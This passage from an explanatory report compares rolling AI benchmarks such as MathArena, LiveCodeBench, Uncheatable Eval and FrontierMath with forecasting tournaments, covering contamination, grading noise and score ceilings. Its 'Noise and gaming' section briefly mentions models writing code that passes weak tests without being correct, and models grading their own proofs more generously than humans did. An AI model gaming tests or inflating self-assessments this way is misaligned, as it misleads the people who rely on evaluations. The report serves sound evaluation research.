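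Repair tasks may be less prone to contamination than contest problems, because thousands of people discuss a popular contest problem, while a routine bug fix may appear in only one place. But their grading is less reliable, because a project's tests can reject a valid fix that differs from the original one. Such faults can be common, as OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Organisers who add tasks every month have less time to find these faults.

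### Mathematics contests

In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics contests between a few hours and a few days after each one ended. Their 2025 results cover 162 problems. Most need only a final answer, which software compares with the official one. A language model checks the comparison, and a person reviews any disagreement. For contests that require proofs, two human experts grade each solution. Each model attempts every problem four times, and its score is the average.

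To look for contamination, the researchers compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the same contest, using human results to adjust for differences in difficulty. On AIME, a well-known qualifying exam for the US olympiad, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than the human results would predict. One early Qwen model scored about 40 points higher. On HMMT, a less famous contest run by Harvard and MIT students, the excess was much smaller, perhaps because fewer of its problems get into training data. The method assumes that the contestants were equally strong in both years, but a change in the contestants could hardly explain a 40-point excess for one model.

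New problems can still resemble old ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. Most were among the easier problems, so the researchers don't think the overlap affected the overall results.

The highest scores in the paper lack the protection that MathArena was designed to provide. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four contests held between February and May 2025, but OpenAI released the model in August. MathArena's leaderboard marks scores like this one. Such scores may well be accurate, but they are no better evidence against contamination than scores on any test a few months old.

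The team still runs MathArena but has changed most of its content. Its follow-up paper, *Beyond Benchmarks* (May 2026), reported that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME and the 2026 HMMT. On the US olympiad, which requires proofs, the best model scored just under 5% in 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% in 2026. The team still updates only one part of the original benchmark, Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles.

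The replacements draw on new research papers. Each month a language model turns recent abstracts into questions, and a person checks them. GPT-5.5 answered 74% of the questions that have a final answer. In another set, models are told to prove statements that the researchers have altered to make them false, and a model passes if it objects or admits that it has no proof. GPT-5.5 passed on 72% and the next best model on 38%. In a third set, models must write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and GPT-5.5 scored 17%. The papers that contain the answers to the first two sets are already online, so the team doesn't let models search the web for those sets.

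### How the protection differs

Unlike a forecasting question, a contest problem is safe from contamination only if the model's training data ended before the solutions appeared. Solutions can be online within hours of a contest, and stated training cutoffs are unreliable.

The difference almost disappears if the organisers test an existing model on the day of the contest and don't let it search. Balunovic and colleagues acknowledge that a company could in theory update a model between the contest and the test, but adding new data to a model normally takes much longer than a few days. The protection is weaker for models released after the contest, which are usually the ones readers care about most. A forecasting benchmark can test each new model on events that are still to come, but a mathematics benchmark may have to wait until next February for another AIME, and meanwhile people compare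 new models on last February's problems.

Even when a model doesn't find a published solution, search is a problem because the model can mix what it finds with what it remembers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) studied this with BrowseComp, a fixed test of finding obscure facts online. With search turned off, one model still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The researchers then had people write 335 new questions that depended on facts less than 90 days old. Every model scored below 2% on these without search, and scores with search were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp.

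Human searchers needed a similar amount of effort for both sets, so the new questions were probably not much harder in themselves. But the researchers also left out widely reported events, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from the facts being recent and how much from them being obscure. By the end of 2026, some models' training data may well include the answers to the new questions.

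### Noise and gaming

The main statistical advantage of rolling benchmarks is that grading a contest answer involves none of the luck that makes forecasting scores noisy. A programmer who solves every problem gets 100% every time.

The choice of problems still adds noise. LiveCodeBench collected about 44 problems a month up to April 2025, so a tester who uses only problems from the three months after a model's cutoff has about 130. A score of 50% then has a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way. Suppose one model solves 80% of problems, another solves 75%, and their results differ on 15%. Detecting that five-point gap reliably takes about 460 problems, or more than ten months of contests.

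MathArena reports an average of 91.3% for GPT-5, with a margin of error of 2.4 points. That margin treats the model's 520 answers, four for each of 130 problems, as independent. If the model always gave the same answer to the same problem, the margin would be 4.9 points. The true margin is probably between the two, and both are large compared with the gap between the top three models, which was less than one point. Fixed benchmarks have the same difficulty, and Oh found that comparisons among the top ten models were less robust than those across a wider field.

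Coding tests can also be wrong. *USA* reports that the official solutions to 12 of 70 problems from NaturalCodeBench, another coding benchmark, failed their own tests. Proofs are harder to grade automatically. Human graders gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 47% on the 2026 US math olympiad. GPT-5.4 gave the same solutions the same score, but Claude gave its own solutions 59% and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66%. MathArena has people review every solution to this contest, which takes time but removes most such errors.

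Even when problems are new, a developer can raise a model's score without making it much better at programming in general. The developer can train it heavily on old contest problems, which teaches real skills but only those that contests reward. The model can also write programs that pass weak tests without being fully correct. If the benchmark dates its problems, the developer can choose which months to report. Codestral's two scores differ by eight points, so the choice of months could affect a score more than a new version of the model would. Organisers can prevent this selective reporting by fixing the period for everyone, as Jain and colleagues did when they compared models only on problems from September 2023 onwards.

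### What counts as a perfect score

Contest problems are meant for people to solve within a few hours, so a perfect score is possible. Once models get close to one, new problems of the same difficulty can't distinguish between them. MathArena's organisers tried to keep the problems hard enough by choosing 12 that every model they tested in August 2025 had failed. By May 2026, the best model solved 80% of them.

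Benchmarks with much harder problems have lasted little longer. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Zibrowius, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions that 49 mathematicians compiled in spring 2026. After five models had each made one attempt, 41 questions remained unsolved. Three of the models then made 20 attempts each, which left 16 unsolved, and a few attempts by two models with more thinking time reduced that to two. Pooling these attempts overstates what a user would get from a single attempt, but the set was close to its ceiling within weeks.

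The hidden-answer test First Proof is close to its ceiling too. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, which runs GPT-6 Astra many times, solved nine of the ten research problems in the test's third batch, and Astra alone solved seven. Each problem was solved by at least one system. A system built on an open model, Kimi K3, solved none, so the test still separated strong systems from weaker ones.

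Forecasting has no known ceiling of this kind. Even perfect probabilities leave some expected error, and nobody knows how much, because the true chances of real events are unknown and depend on what information a forecaster could have had. The lowest error so far shows only that the minimum is probably no higher.

This makes progress in forecasting hard to interpret. In October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101. If the limit was 0.07, the model could have improved by at most 0.031, and if it was 0.02, by at most 0.081. Organisers know they need harder problems when contest scores stop rising at 97%, but when forecasting scores stop improving, they can't tell whether models have reached the limit or have stopped getting better for some other reason. Repeated attempts don't help, because each event happens only once.

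### Predicting newly published text

A different kind of rolling benchmark has no questions at all. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, measure how well a model predicts newly published text. A language model works through a text in small pieces called tokens, and gives a probability to each possible next token. The better it predicts the text, the fewer bits a computer needs to store the text with the model's help. If a model gives the correct token a probability of *p*, storing that token takes −log₂ *p* bits. If *B* is the total for a text of *n* bytes, the compression rate is

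100 × *B* / (8*n*)

If a model gives each correct token a 25% probability, each token takes two bits to encode. If the average token is four bytes long, or 32 bits, the compression rate is 2/32, or 6.25%, and a lower rate is better. The total number of bits is also a logarithmic score, like the one Metaculus uses, so overstated confidence does not improve a model's score on average.

Tan and colleagues tested 80 models on 7,000 samples collected in July 2026, including news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and computer code. The 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 had the best overall rate, at 6.00%. Grading is fast and fairly precise because there is so much text and no need to judge answers.

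Despite the name, the researchers don't claim that the test rules out contamination. They note that publication dates may be incomplete, and that a model may have seen an earlier copy of the same text. New text also repeats a lot of old text, such as standard passages in computer code. The samples also age, so the organisers have to keep collecting new ones.

The overall score also depends on the mix of texts, as a forecasting score depends on the mix of questions. Ten of the 14 categories are scientific papers or code. Qwen3.5-9B beats the older Llama 3.1-8B overall (6.59% against 6.79%, where lower is better), but Llama does better on news (8.01% against 8.60%).

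The link between a model's compression rate and its usefulness is less clear. Across the 80 models, those that compressed technical text better tended to score higher on MMLU, a broad exam (rank correlation −0.884). Larger models tend to do better on both measures, so this correlation doesn't show that the test can pick the more useful of two models of the same size. The test also works only on base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, and it needs their probabilities for each token. These requirements exclude most commercial chatbots.

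Text prediction, like forecasting, has an unknown limit, since no model can predict every word of a new novel. Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to the results that levels off at a compression rate of 5.3% as models get larger. A curve fitted only to the best models of each size levels off at 5.0%. Both figures are projections from current models, and a new design could achieve a lower rate.

### Problems that nobody has solved

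Unsolved mathematics problems have no known answer to leak. The research group Epoch AI built a benchmark from problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve (*FrontierMath*). For each problem, mathematicians and programmers write a program that can check a proposed solution even though nobody knows one. Epoch AI gives each model four attempts, with web search, and asks a mathematician to confirm any solution before counting it (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

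This combines the protection of a live evaluation with the quick grading of a contest. It can also produce results that are valuable in themselves. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first problem AI solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper that its two authors had tried and failed several times to settle. AI later solved a second problem, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

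*FrontierMath Erdős*, a related benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, makes it easier to compare models. It uses 68 of the 652 problems that were still open in August 2026 on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, a score of 3%.

Such a low score doesn't mean that Astra is bad at mathematics. A problem counted as open only if every person and every earlier AI system had failed to solve it, so scores had to start near zero. With only two problems solved, the test is also of little use for comparing models.

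Unsolved problems have their own weaknesses as benchmarks. Lean can confirm that a proof matches the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement captures the original question. Related results may also be in the training data, so a model might need only a small further step to solve the problem, though mathematicians would still count that as a real solution.

The protection ends for each problem when someone publishes a solution. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new results from an internal model. If a release like that includes a solution to a benchmark problem, later models can find the answer by searching or learn it in training. The organisers then have to retire the problem, so later models take a slightly different test from the first model.

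Credit can also be hard to assign. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* reports that the organization changed its rules in September 2026 for problems that people and AI solve together. Epoch AI also sells access to the verifiers, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. A company with a verifier can check as many attempts as it can afford. This isn't cheating, because the solutions that pass are valid, but it makes comparisons with other companies unfair. Adamczewski and Bloom's fixed budget avoids this problem.

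### Forecasting tournaments and rolling benchmarks compared

The table leaves out unsolved problems and text prediction.

| | Forecasting tournaments | Rolling benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of answers | No outcome exists when the model responds, unless news breaks before the deadline | Answers exist and can spread within hours; later models and models with search may have seen them |
| Noise | High, because unlikely events sometimes happen | Low for final answers and good tests; higher for proofs and software repair |
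| Delay | Days to months | Hours to days |
| Sample size | About 100 questions a season shared with professionals at Metaculus; 500 per ForecastBench round, many of them related | About 30 problems in a mathematics contest; about 44 a month in LiveCodeBench up to April 2025 |
| Ceiling | Unknown, because some error is unavoidable | 100%, which the best models have nearly reached on several contests |
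| Main way to game it | Copying market prices, or betting on related outcomes to finish first | Training for the contest format, exploiting weak tests or choosing favourable months |
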